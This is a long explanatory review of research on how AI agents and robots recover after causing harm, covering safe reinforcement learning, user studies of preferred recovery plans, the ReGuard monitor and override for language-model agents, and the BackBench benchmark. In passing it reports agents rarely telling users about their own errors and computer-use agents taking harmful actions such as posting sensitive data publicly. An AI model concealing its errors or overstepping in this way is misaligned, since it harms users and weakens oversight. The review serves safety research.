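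For example, a cart at position 3 moving outwards at a speed of 2 needs 4 units to stop, so it overshoots the limit and comes to rest at 7. If it keeps accelerating towards the centre, it spends about 5.7 seconds out of bounds.

In this experiment, RESPO returned the cart to the feasible set and the method of Yu and colleagues did not. Ganai and colleagues had set the cost to 1 for any violation, however large, so the peak cost was 1 whether the cart returned or stayed outside permanently. The learned peak value was therefore close to 1 across the whole infeasible region, which gave the agent no signal to guide it back.

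That choice of cost favours RESPO. With a graded cost, the rival method could have lowered its peak cost by braking, but once the cart had stopped at 7, returning would not have lowered the peak further. The test illustrates the theory well, but it consists of plotted trajectories on a two-variable system and gives no success rate.

### Two drones and an order of priority

Ganai and colleagues also gave two drones a task in which they could not keep every rule. The drones had to fly through a narrow tunnel one at a time. The rules, in order of priority, were that the drones must never hit the wall, should stay more than 0.5 metres apart to avoid a collision, and should stay within 0.8 metres of each other to communicate. The researchers learned a separate estimate of future harm for each of the first two rules.

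The drones never touched the wall under RESPO. One moved aside to let the other through, and they briefly came closer than 0.5 metres. They later drifted more than 0.8 metres apart while one waited, but were back in range by the end. Drones hit the wall under the three comparison methods, which combine all the rules into one sum with learned weights.

Ranking the rules is closer to the choices in a real recovery than counting violations, because the agent has to accept one harm to avoid another. However, the researchers chose the order themselves, reasoning that hitting a wall is worse than breaking a cautious rule about distance. That seems right for two drones in an empty tunnel. If one of them carried something fragile, or people stood below, the owner might rank the rules differently, and the agent would have no way of finding out.

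### Learning only from recordings

An agent can also learn without acting, from a fixed set of recordings that includes unsafe behaviour. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) presents one such method, FOCAL. Like the method of Yu and colleagues, it pursues reward in feasible states and minimises peak harm in the others. It also keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, because estimates for untried actions are unreliable.

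When it runs, FOCAL generates several candidate actions (16 in one set of tests) and, from those it predicts are safe, chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. If it predicts that none are safe, it chooses the one with the lowest predicted violation, which amounts to a simple recovery policy. It also varies its candidates less as danger approaches.

The paper tests FOCAL on 26 simulated tasks, with three training runs and 20 test episodes per run. It scales reward so that 0 equals the worst recorded episode and 1 equals the best, and scales cost so that 1 equals the permitted average per episode. The table compares FOCAL with plain imitation of the recordings and with FISOR, an earlier method that also separates feasible from infeasible states.

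| Simulator | Imitation: reward, cost | FISOR: reward, cost | FOCAL: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | 0.49, 7.67 | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.47, 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 0.72, 10.58 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.54, 0.17 |
| MetaDrive (9 driving tasks) | 0.40, 3.21 | 0.36, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.70 |

FOCAL and FISOR were the only methods whose average safety cost stayed within the limit on every task. FOCAL earned more reward in the first two simulators. In the driving tasks it earned about the same as FISOR at nearly three times the cost, so it is not a clear improvement there. But FOCAL is much faster, taking 1.43 seconds for a thousand steps of a walking task, compared with about 18 for FISOR. Speed matters because a slow recovery policy can act too late to help.

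An agent can stay within the cost limit but still come close to it and perform poorly at the task. In one of the car tasks, FOCAL's average cost was 0.91 of the limit of 10, or about 9 per episode. Its reward was 0.00, no better than the worst recorded episode.

An average cost below the limit can also hide a run that exceeded it. In another car task, the mean cost across the three runs was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Because costs cannot be negative, one run must have had a cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the limit, while the other two had almost none.

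FOCAL's more serious limitation for recovery after harm is how it represents a violation. It assigns a value of −1 to every state without a cost and 25 to every state with one. An exact critic would therefore rate all actions in a harmful state equally, as the safety critic in *Recovery RL* does. In those states, training only pulls the agent towards the recorded actions, so it will return to safety about as well as the recorded agents did. The benchmark would not show this directly, because it measures average cost and not how long an agent takes to return to safety.

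### What simulated harm leaves out

In a simulator, an engineer can start the same robot in the same bad position a thousand times, remove one component to see what changes, or try twenty thresholds overnight. Rare failures are hard to rule out without many trials. A policy that completes 20 test episodes without a violation could still fail in up to 14% of episodes, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 3,000 episodes without a violation, which few laboratories could run on a physical robot, the bound drops to 0.1%.

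Even so, a low rate in simulation transfers only if the simulator resembles the place where the robot will work. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose developers addressed this gap by training it in simulation with a learned override, adjusting it in a laboratory and then testing it in real indoor spaces. This staged training deals with unfamiliar rooms, but it cannot account for harms that the developers left out of the constraints.

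The block task shows how narrowly code can define harm. A block that tips by 14 degrees brings no penalty, and one that tips by 16 counts the same as one that flies off the table. A gripper could scratch every block in the workspace without being penalized. Similarly, the humanoid that Xu and colleagues trained to fall and get up again would learn nothing from breaking a glass table on the way down, unless somebody had put the table and its value into the simulation.

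Measuring harm on a physical robot can be just as indirect. On the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a neural network to detect collisions from the robot's joint positions and other readings. A light touch that the network missed would have counted as safe, so the agent could have learned to repeat it.

Every experiment here also assumes how to weigh harms against each other and against the task. The score for *Recovery RL* counts every toppled block equally, and RESPO adds up costs that a programmer chose. Someone who shares a kitchen with the robot might prefer that it stop and ask before it moves a hand away from the milk, or might find the question more annoying than the spill. Running more simulated episodes can't settle which they would prefer, because the simulator doesn't include any people.

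## Studies of what people want from a recovery

The people around an agent should judge how it recovers from a harmful state. Li and colleagues surveyed two groups of people about how agents that operate computers should recover. They described a harm that an agent had caused, showed two written recovery plans and asked which one the agent should carry out. They later trained a reward model on the second group's answers.

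### Eight attributes from 40 comparisons

The first study looked for the qualities that people notice in a recovery plan. Each of the 20 participants judged two pairs of plans, for a total of 40 comparisons. For each pair, they imagined that the harm had happened to them, wrote what they liked and disliked about each plan, then chose one and explained why. The researchers sorted these comments into themes and derived eight attributes, each with a scale from 1 to 5.

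| Attribute | What a high rating means |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | If it works as intended, the plan deals with every aspect of the problem and every harm |
| Focus | The plan targets the core problem without overreach, unnecessary changes or excessive complexity |
| Likelihood of success | The plan will probably work without major unforeseen problems |
| Speed | The agent can finish the whole plan quickly |
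| Long-term resolution | The plan prevents the same harm from recurring and is easy to maintain |
| Side harms | The plan avoids new harms, such as downtime or legal risks |
| Communication | The plan informs affected users and other stakeholders clearly about the problem and its resolution |
| Autonomy | The plan respects users' choices and consults them where appropriate |

The comments also showed how differently people can judge a recovery. One participant chose a plan because it stopped the damage at once, and dismissed the alternative as mostly paperwork. Another, whose scenario involved losses of millions of dollars, rejected a plan that stopped the harm because it did nothing for those who had already lost money.

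### What decided the choices

In the main study, 230 participants each received five pairs of plans to compare. The revised paper of May 2026 reports 1,130 comparisons, fewer than the 1,150 in Li and colleagues' conference abstract. A language model, GPT-4.1, wrote the 775 scenarios and the plans. In one example from its instructions, an agent has retrained a program that screens job applications, and the program now gives strong candidates low scores. The agent could restore the old version at once, run both versions side by side for a day, or ask people to take over the screening.

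Participants rated both plans on all eight attributes and then said which one they would want. The researchers analysed the answers with a logistic regression. It works like the Bradley-Terry model, except that it builds a plan's score from its ratings:

log of the odds of choosing A over B = sum of [ weight × (rating of A − rating of B) ]

The table gives the estimated weights. The intervals and the last column are calculated from the published weights and standard errors.

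| Attribute | Weight | 95% interval | Effect of one extra point on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | +0.258 | 0.11 to 0.41 | × 1.29 |
| Focus | +0.249 | 0.09 to 0.41 | × 1.28 |
| Side harms (avoided) | +0.089 | −0.10 to 0.28 | × 1.09 |
| Communication | +0.086 | −0.05 to 0.23 | × 1.09 |
| Autonomy | +0.054 | −0.10 to 0.21 | × 1.06 |
| Likelihood of success | −0.023 | −0.21 to 0.16 | × 0.98 |
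| Long-term resolution | −0.082 | −0.22 to 0.06 | × 0.92 |
| Comprehensiveness | −0.319 | −0.52 to −0.12 | × 0.73 |

Suppose someone compares two plans for cleaning the hijacked computer, rolling back the update or wiping the disk and changing every password. They rate the rollback one point faster, one point more focused and two points less comprehensive, and they rate the plans equally on everything else. The sum is 0.258 + 0.249 + 2 × 0.319 = 1.145, which gives odds of about 3.1 to 1 in favour of the rollback, or a probability of 76%.

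More than half of that sum comes from the rollback being less comprehensive. If comprehensiveness had no weight, the odds would be only 1.7 to 1. The odds therefore depend heavily on whether people prefer a recovery that repairs less. Li and colleagues suggest that thorough plans may put people off because they seem complex or slow. But the regression already controls for ratings of speed and focus, and the definition of focus includes complexity. Their explanation works only if those two ratings did not fully measure what bothered people.

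The negative weight may also come from overlap between the attributes. Someone who finds a plan comprehensive will probably also expect its results to last. If those two ratings always rose and fell together, the data would determine only the sum of their weights, about −0.40. A weight of zero for comprehensiveness and −0.40 for long-term resolution would then fit just as well. Real ratings overlap less than this, but any overlap makes a single weight hard to interpret. A cleaner experiment would change one attribute at a time, such as by offering the same plan with a running time of ten minutes or an hour.

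The five weights near zero also need careful interpretation. The interval for side harms reaches 0.28, so the data are compatible with side harms mattering as much as speed. Participants may also have read the side-harms question in opposite ways. The question was "Are there any side harms caused by Plan A?", but the attribute was defined as the degree to which the plan *avoids* new harms. Participants who answered the question literally would rate a damaging plan high, while those who followed the definition would rate it low. If the sample included both, their answers partly cancelled out.

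People probably do care whether a recovery plan works, even though reliability had a weight of −0.023 in this study. GPT-4.1 was instructed to write realistic plans, so participants probably saw few that were bound to fail. It is also hard to judge a plan's chance of success from a written summary, even for someone who can program. The study therefore doesn't justify ignoring reliability when designing an agent.

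### How the scenario changes the weights

The weights are averages over scenarios as different as a traffic-routing service and a mental health app. To see whether the weights change with the subject, Li and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation to extract ten topics from the scenario texts. This statistical method finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts and describes each text as a mixture of those groups. For example, a scenario might be 70% mental health support and 30% access provisioning (giving people accounts and permissions).

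The weight of an attribute then depends on the mixture:

weight = β + γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + … + γ₁₀t₁₀

Here t₁ to t₁₀ are the shares of the ten topics, and each γ is an *interaction coefficient*. For autonomy and mental health support, γ is +0.260. A scenario entirely about mental health support adds 0.260 to the weight of autonomy, and one that is half about it adds 0.130. In the first case, each extra point for autonomy multiplies the odds by an additional factor of 1.30.

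Communication also gained weight in mental health support (+0.210) and gained the most in access provisioning (+0.309), but it lost weight in social media scenarios (−0.125). Speed gained the most in urban routing (+0.237), compared with +0.036 in online gaming. These shifts make sense because a delay in a traffic system prolongs harm on the road, and someone who has confided in a mental health app may feel that a silent repair is a second intrusion. The preference against comprehensive plans did not change reliably with the topic.

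The coefficients are more useful for comparing topics than as absolute amounts. All ten are positive for focus, but because the topic shares add up to 1, the same constant could be subtracted from every γ and added to β without changing any prediction. This would leave the differences between topics unchanged, so we can still say that focus counted for more in cloud energy management (+0.400) than in community platforms (+0.118).

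The precision of these coefficients is also doubtful. The 95% interval for autonomy in mental health support is 0.07 wide, while the interval for the average weight of autonomy is about 0.31 wide. An estimate for one of the ten topics would normally be less certain than the average over all ten. A fitting method that pulls coefficients towards zero can produce intervals this narrow, which then understate the real uncertainty. The pattern across topics is plausible, but another sample of scenarios might well rank the topics differently.

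### When two people disagree about the same plans

For 130 pairs of plans, a second participant made the same comparison. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far their agreement exceeded what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.15, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If participants chose the first and second plan about equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and this kappa means they agreed on 57.5% of the pairs, or about 75 of 130, compared with 65 expected by chance. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for kappa runs from about −0.02 to 0.32, so agreement may have been no better than chance.

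Li and colleagues regard this as evidence of "genuine normative diversity" in how people weigh speed, thoroughness and autonomy. It could also be noise from a hard task. Participants had to understand an invented technical incident, read two plans by the same language model and answer 16 rating questions before they chose. Li and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 to write scenarios with no single clear best remedy. Many pairs must therefore have been close calls, on which even people with the same values could choose differently.

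The agreement rate cannot show which of the two views is right, because both can produce the same rate. Suppose everyone has the same values, but each person picks the plan that suits those values only 69% of the time. Two people then agree on 0.69² + 0.31², or about 57%, of pairs of plans. They would agree just as often if nobody made mistakes but, in each pair, 69% of people preferred one plan and 31% the other.

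Asking people the same questions twice would show whether they disagree because their answers are noisy or because their values differ. If the answers are noisy, people will repeat their earlier choice only about 57% of the time, whereas if their values differ, nearly everyone will repeat it. The second round would have to come some weeks later, so that people didn't just remember their first answers. Both causes probably contribute, and the rate of self-agreement would show how much each one does. It would also help to add a few pairs with an obvious answer, because if two people often disagree about a plan that depends on a backup that doesn't exist, the task is too hard.

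If the disagreement is noise, a researcher can find the shared preference by collecting more judgments of each pair. If people's values differ, collecting more judgments only measures the split more precisely, and the agent needs to know which kind of owner it has. Differing values could also explain some of the weights near zero. If half of the participants gave autonomy a weight of +0.5 and the other half −0.4, the average would be about +0.05, close to the reported value, even though almost everyone cared about autonomy.

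The sample was also narrow. All participants lived in the United States, spoke English as their first language, held a degree and reported programming skills. The researchers did not select them for experience of mental health apps or the other services in the scenarios, and the participants had not suffered the harms they were judging. Someone who had lost a year of work might see more merit in a thorough repair, and less in a quick, tidy one, than someone imagining the loss.

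### Whether to act or to ask

People who work with an agent want it to consult them, but not constantly. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use commercial agents for jobs such as booking a trip or turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked being able to check the work only at the end. But one of them said that if every step needed checking, it would be easier to do the job without an agent.

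When something had gone wrong, the participants usually read through the agent's history from the beginning until they found the error. They corrected it, and the agent redid everything after it. A late check can therefore waste time. Suppose a task has 20 steps of one minute each and the agent makes a mistake at step 5. If the user finds it at the end, the agent spends 16 minutes redoing steps, compared with 6 minutes if the user checks after step 10. Checks also take time, so Zhou and colleagues built a model that schedules them to minimize the expected total time.

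They then asked 48 people to supervise agents and repair the agents' mistakes in three kinds of task, both with these intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. Thirty-nine preferred the intermediate checks, which also shortened the work by 13.5% on average.

This result may be compatible with that of Li and colleagues, who found no clear average weight for autonomy, because a wish for speed could explain both. The intermediate checks saved time, so people who mainly wanted a quick result would have preferred them too. The studies also concern different moments. Zhou and colleagues' checks come before a mistake has spread, when a pause only takes up the user's time. During a recovery, a pause may do harm, because the hijacked computer keeps attacking strangers while its owner reads the question.

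The kind of action the agent is about to take also seems to matter. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports on students who used a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw. The task that the researchers presented as having the highest stakes drew no more demand for confirmation than the low-stakes tasks. A different task did, and the researchers think this was because it involved an action that the agent could not undo or that other people would see. The tasks differed in several ways, so the study shows only that high stakes are not enough to increase demand for confirmation. To find the cause, an experiment would have to vary reversibility and visibility separately.

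If irreversibility is what matters, an agent could disconnect the hijacked computer from the network without asking, since the owner can reconnect it in seconds, but it should ask before wiping the disk or writing to customers. None of the eight attributes covers whether a step can be undone. Plans to disconnect the computer and to wipe it could both score well on speed or likelihood of success, but the owner would object only if the agent wiped it without asking.

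Users also seem willing to do part of the repair. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment by Foosherian and colleagues on chat agents that misunderstand a request. Either the agent learned the user's phrasing, the user learned the agent's, or both adapted. People liked it best when both adapted and least when only they had to. A misunderstood request is a mild failure, though, and users may be less willing to share the work after a serious one, such as having their accounts emptied.

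### Explanations, apologies and repairs

An agent that has caused harm also has to decide what to tell people about it. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and then corrected it. The chatbot gave a wrong reservation time, invented an academic reference, or suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who had said she liked problem solving and teamwork. Participants chose between two apologies at a time. A rote apology said only "I'm sorry", an explanatory one gave the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one acknowledged its effect on the user.

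Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall and for the wrong reservation time. For the stereotyped career advice, they preferred the empathic apology. The explanatory apology in that case attributed the error to the training data, which some participants took as an excuse. For the invented reference, participants had no statistically clear favorite.

These preferences varied with people's traits. People who enjoyed chatting with chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology, and people who strongly wanted to understand and control a chatbot were more likely to choose the explanation. Pure noise would not correlate with such traits, so the result gives some support to Li and colleagues' view that people want different things from a recovery. However, it concerns apologies and cannot show how much of the disagreement in their data was real.

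Participants disagreed about whether the career advice was a serious error. In their written reactions, 40% treated it as minor and 19% as major. Li and colleagues assume a harm classifier that labels every state as harmful or safe, so it would have to give the advice a single label despite this disagreement.

Every apology in this experiment came with the same successful repair. That was a sensible way to isolate the wording, but the results therefore cannot show how much people value an apology compared with a better repair. Like the participants who judged recovery plans, these participants were imagining themselves as the injured party.

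*RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which participants experienced a robot's failures themselves. The robot was a crash cart, a trolley that holds emergency medicines and equipment and helps staff find them. In a laboratory and a hospital, 41 people searched for items while a hidden operator made the robot fail in speech, timing, comprehension or search. Afterwards, most preferred that the robot recover by speaking, and far fewer chose lights, other signals or a combination. Participants became less confused but more frustrated as failures repeated. The emergencies were not real, so nobody had to choose between an explanation and a patient's safety.

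People in both of these studies cared about what the system told them, even though communication had no clear average weight in the choice between recovery plans. The studies asked different questions, and someone may want a spoken correction from a robot without preferring a worse repair that comes with one. Agents usually don't provide even the correction. In one set of runs in *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, all but one of the models told the user about an error at most 6% of the time when nobody had given them a plan.

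Other research suggests that a successful repair does more for trust than anything the system says. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched videos of a robot and then chose whether to bet on its next success or on a fair coin, losing $2 of their payment if they lost the bet. When the robot failed and then succeeded in the same video, people bet on it as readily as when it had succeeded straight away, even though it had not apologised or explained anything. Betting money is a better test of trust than a questionnaire, but the viewers had nothing else at stake, and a second attempt could fix the failures they saw.

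*When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for robots' apologies, denials, promises and explanations. According to studies summarised in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and a broken promise reduces trust more than a simpler response would have. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports that no purely verbal strategy fully restores trust after repeated failures. By contrast, a robot that showed it had improved ended up more trusted than it was at the start.

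This last result is hard to reconcile with the weight of −0.082 for long-term resolution, which does not indicate that people favour a plan because it prevents a recurrence. The results may differ because participants who judged the recovery plans saw each incident only once. They never saw the same agent repeat a mistake later, which is when a quick, narrow fix becomes annoying. A study that followed users through several incidents could test whether they still prefer speed after the second one.

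### Learning limits from people

In these studies, people judge a repair or an apology. Other researchers try to learn where people draw the boundary between safe and unsafe, a boundary that the theory of feasible sets takes as given. The methods differ mainly in what the person has to do.

The least demanding way to give feedback is a stop button. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person watches a robot and ends the run when it becomes unsafe. The method then applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past examples to set a warning threshold with a chosen error rate. In *TraCeS* (2025), the person labels whole runs instead of marking the moment a run becomes unsafe, and the algorithm estimates which steps broke the unstated rule.

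An agent can also infer limits from what experts avoid. If a driver who is paid by the delivery always avoids a short cut, the short cut is probably off limits. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, apply this approach to tasks in which the agent knows the rewards but not the constraints. But experts also leave many harmless actions untried. An agent that avoids everything the experts didn't do will be too cautious, and one that pursues reward beyond their example may take unsafe steps. The paper's method scores each action on both expected reward and apparent safety to balance the two.

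People's choices between two options can reveal constraints as well as preferences. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes an existing method, Safe RLHF, that learns a reward and a constraint from separate kinds of label, so a person can mark one plan as both more useful and more dangerous than another. The paper itself deals with the more common case in which people give a single answer that mixes several aims in unknown proportions.

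Li and colleagues' final question, about which plan a participant would want, produces a single answer of this kind. Someone who rejected a plan might have found it slow, or might have thought that no agent should ever be allowed to do such a thing. A reward model gives the plan a lower score in either case, and a plan can make up for a lower score by being faster. Asking separately whether each plan was acceptable at all would have distinguished an objection from a mild dislike.

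Methods that learn limits, like robot experiments that end at the first violation, don't show how an agent should recover after harm. Experts who never break a rule don't demonstrate how to make amends, and a run that a person stops contains nothing after the stop. A person who halts a robot arm just before it hits a glass shows where the limit is, but not whether they would accept a 1% chance of the arm going further, or what it should do once there is broken glass on the floor.

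## Experiments with language-model agents

Stopping a language-model agent can itself cause harm, whereas a stopped robot arm usually does no further damage. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an agent steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed. Most guardrails, the programs that check a language model's output, can only block commands they judge unsafe, which would leave the car to hit the obstacle with nobody steering. Refusal works when someone asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions, because saying nothing leaves the world as it was, but not when a situation will get worse unless somebody acts.

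Pandya and colleagues therefore built ReGuard, a preventive override for language-model agents. Like *Recovery RL*, it combines a monitor with a recovery policy, which they call the fallback policy.

### Failure measured in outcomes

A text classifier is unlikely to flag the words "add to cart", even if the purchase leaves the user unable to pay the rent. ReGuard instead learns from a *failure margin* ℓ(s), which measures how far the state is from failure. For a shopping agent with a budget of $50, the margin is 50 minus the cart total, so a $42 cart has a margin of 8 and a $65 cart has a margin of −15. For a car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. Positive margins are safe, the opposite of the sign convention for constraints in the earlier sections.

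Given the agent's internal summary z of what it has observed, ReGuard estimates a value for each action a from a discounted safety equation:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s′) + γ · min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Here s′ and z′ are the state and the summary after the action. The minimum is the smallest margin on the safest remaining path, much like the reachability values described earlier. The first term gives extra weight to the next margin, which makes training converge. If Q is zero or less, the recovery policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest Q.

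Suppose a car can no longer avoid a crash, and its margins over the next four steps will be 3, 2, 1 and −1. With γ = 0.99, the value Pandya and colleagues used, the action at the first step has a Q of −0.91, so the monitor intervenes at once. With γ = 0.5, the same action has a Q of 2, and the monitor would allow it.

ReGuard is a further-trained version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. It treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and its usual output scores as values of Q. A sentence changes nothing in the world until it is complete, so discounting applies only between complete outputs. Developers who train language models this way often add a penalty for departing from the original model's wording, which keeps the text readable. Pandya and colleagues left the penalty out because it would shift Q, and the monitor depends on whether Q is above or below zero. They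 instead restricted ReGuard to tokens that were likely under the original model.

### A car that cannot stop

In the driving simulation, a car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles towards a goal on the right. At each step the agent reads a description of the scene and chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues first let each recovery policy steer for the whole journey. The comparison included a policy with access to the true state, which served as an upper bound, and five general-purpose language models with no training on the task. Two further policies learned from labels on single actions, one with labels from the true-state policy and the other with labels from a language model acting as a judge.

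| What steered the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Policy trained on the true-state policy's labels | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's labels | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The other three general-purpose models reached the goal in 22% to 23% of runs. ReGuard had trained in this simulator for 66 hours and these models had no experience with it, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a newer model, or one with more time to reason, would drive. The gap between the two policies trained on labels is more informative. It shows that labels on single actions can teach good steering if they reflect where each action leads, but the labels from a language model that judged the actions from text often did not.

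ReGuard's monitor blocked only 1% of the actions after which the best recovery policy could still have kept the car safe, whereas GPT-5 flagged 94% of them as unsafe. But the monitor overestimated ReGuard's ability to recover, approving 44% of the actions after which ReGuard's own recovery policy failed. For an override, approving an unsafe action is a more dangerous error than blocking a safe one, and it resembles the late warnings that may explain many failures of *Recovery RL*.

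Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as an override for three language models of different sizes. They compared it with a guardrail based on LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. That guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it blocked an action. A real car would have kept moving. The guardrail brought no more cars to the goal than the unprotected models. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models, although it had been trained with only the smallest.

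Giving the LlamaGuard monitor a recovery policy hardly helped, even when it was the policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs. The monitor looked only one step ahead, so it gave no warning when a car was still safe but had already left the feasible set. By the time it reacted, steering could not prevent the crash. ReGuard trains its monitor and recovery policy together, so the monitor learns how much time the recovery policy needs.

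### Shopping carts and a stubborn driver

In the shopping test, the agent had a limited number of steps to bring a cart in a simulated web shop under $50 before checkout. In one example, it could remove at most five items, so it had to pick expensive ones. That cart starts over budget, but the user loses no money until checkout, so removing items is still an override before harm.

ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The three Llama models without special training succeeded with four or five. ReGuard's lead of two carts over the best of these is weak evidence that the training helped. GPT-4o's result suggests that a capable general model may already be able to recover well in familiar tasks, and that specialised training matters more where the right action is hard to infer from text.

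In the third setting, ReGuard could only advise the driver, which was another language model. One version of the driver followed advice only if it found the advice urgent. ReGuard learned to suggest steering left to get closer to the goal when the driver was cooperative, and to warn the stubborn driver about the obstacle, with the instruction in capital letters.

When ReGuard gave advice at every step, the ordinary driver succeeded in 84.9% of runs, compared with 82.4% when the untrained version of the same model gave the advice. For the stubborn driver, the figures were 53.3% and 42.9%. When ReGuard gave advice only if the driver's intended action looked dangerous, the success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2% for the ordinary driver and from 26.4% to 41.6% for the stubborn one. These gains are larger, but they are measured against a driver who received no advice. ReGuard's prompt also included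 the correct steering action, computed by the true-state policy, so it only had to put that action into words. Much of the improvement may come from the correct action rather than from how ReGuard expressed it.

The override intervened in 62% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the stubborn one. A person who heard urgent warnings that often might start to ignore them. The simulated driver could not show this, because its model stayed fixed.

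Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety, and they say they do not propose letting language models drive cars. Their method needs a simulator that reports when harm occurs. It also learns a single definition of failure, so a user with a different budget or idea of danger may need a newly trained guardrail.

### Choosing among ten plans

Agents can also do serious damage when nobody has asked for anything harmful. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* describes a search for ordinary instructions that lead computer-use agents to act unsafely. The search found hundreds of such cases in agents that included Claude 4.5 Opus and OpenAI's Operator. If an override misses one of these cases, the agent is left in a harmful state, and the method of Li and colleagues starts from that state.

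Searching over complete sequences of clicks for the highest score R(τ) would take too much computation, so the method has three steps. First, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a description of the harm and of the desktop and writes ten recovery plans. Next, a second model picks the best one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then carries it out, with permission to skip or change steps if something unexpected happens.

Li and colleagues built two versions of the second step. In the *rubric* version, GPT-4.1 receives the eight attributes from the user study and compares the ten plans in pairs. It judges each of the 45 pairs in both orders, because language models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. If the two answers conflict, the pair counts as a tie. The agent receives the plan with the most wins.

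The other version uses a reward model. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, on 90% of the 1,130 choices people had made between plans and kept the rest to check its progress. Training took less than half an hour on one graphics processor. The model scores each plan, so it needs only ten evaluations, compared with 90 for the rubric version.

The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's plans for invented incidents at organisations such as a hospital network, but at test time it had to score Claude's plans for a single Linux desktop. It also had to learn from participants who often disagreed.

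### BackBench

To test the method, Li and colleagues created BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a virtual Linux desktop. The tasks cover five categories of harm:

- availability, where someone loses access to a system or resource
- financial harm
- integrity, which means lost, corrupted or manipulated data
- deliberate misuse of a system to cause harm
- security, including exposed personal data

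Each category has four to six starting situations, and each situation appears twice, once with a limit of 15 steps and once with 50. The agent is told its limit. The best recovery can differ between the two limits, because someone with little time may be right to contain the damage and leave the repair for later.

In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information to a public channel of a mock version of the chat service Slack, instead of the accounting team's private channel. Li and colleagues illustrate a recovery in which the agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team can open the spreadsheet, posts it in the right channel and explains the mistake. Under the planning instructions, the agent had no credentials for sending email, so BackBench provides little evidence of how well an agent would notify people outside the systems on its screen.

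A recovery has no single correct end state, so Li and colleagues asked people to compare recoveries. Thirty participants each judged ten pairs of videos that showed two agents dealing with the same harm. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices and converted the results to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. On this scale, a lead of D points corresponds to

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

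| Comparison | Lead in points | Calculation | Estimated win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model against Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 120 | 1 / (1 + 0.501) | 67% |
| Rubric against Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 75 | 1 / (1 + 0.649) | 61% |
| Reward model against rubric | 45 | 1 / (1 + 0.772) | 56% |

Both methods beat the unaided agent by more than chance would explain (p = 0.004 for the reward model and 0.008 for the rubric). The improvement is moderate, since raters would still prefer the unaided agent's recovery about one time in three. The ratings are also purely relative, so they don't measure how many of the 50 tasks ended in a safe state. For example, an agent that leaves a virus running but writes a helpful note about it beats one that leaves it running and writes nothing.

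### Planning or preferences

Li and colleagues suggest that the reward model did better than the rubric because it had learned from people how priorities change with the situation. They also used GPT-4.1 as an automated judge to compare written summaries of the recoveries in pairs, and its judgments cast doubt on this explanation.

| Comparison | Win rate from human raters | Win rate from GPT-4.1 |
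|---|---|---|
| Reward model against Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| Rubric against Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 60.7% | 75.3% |
| Reward model against rubric | 56.5% | 40.2% |

GPT-4.1 also rated both methods above the unaided agent, but it ranked the rubric first. Li and colleagues say that the difference between the two methods lies within the confidence intervals of both evaluations, so neither ranking is well established. The reversal may also have occurred because GPT-4.1 had chosen the plans in the rubric version and was likely to rate recoveries that followed them highly. The evidence does not show that using a model trained on people's choices leads to better plans than using a written list of what people value.

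It is also unclear how much either method of choosing a plan contributed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone started acting without a plan, whereas with either method the agent had a plan that considered the harm, compared possible responses and fitted the step limit. Any such plan might help, even one drawn at random from the ten, but the paper reports no run with a randomly chosen plan. If an agent with a random plan had scored 80 points above the unaided one, the reward model's choice would account for only 40 of the 120 points gained with that method.

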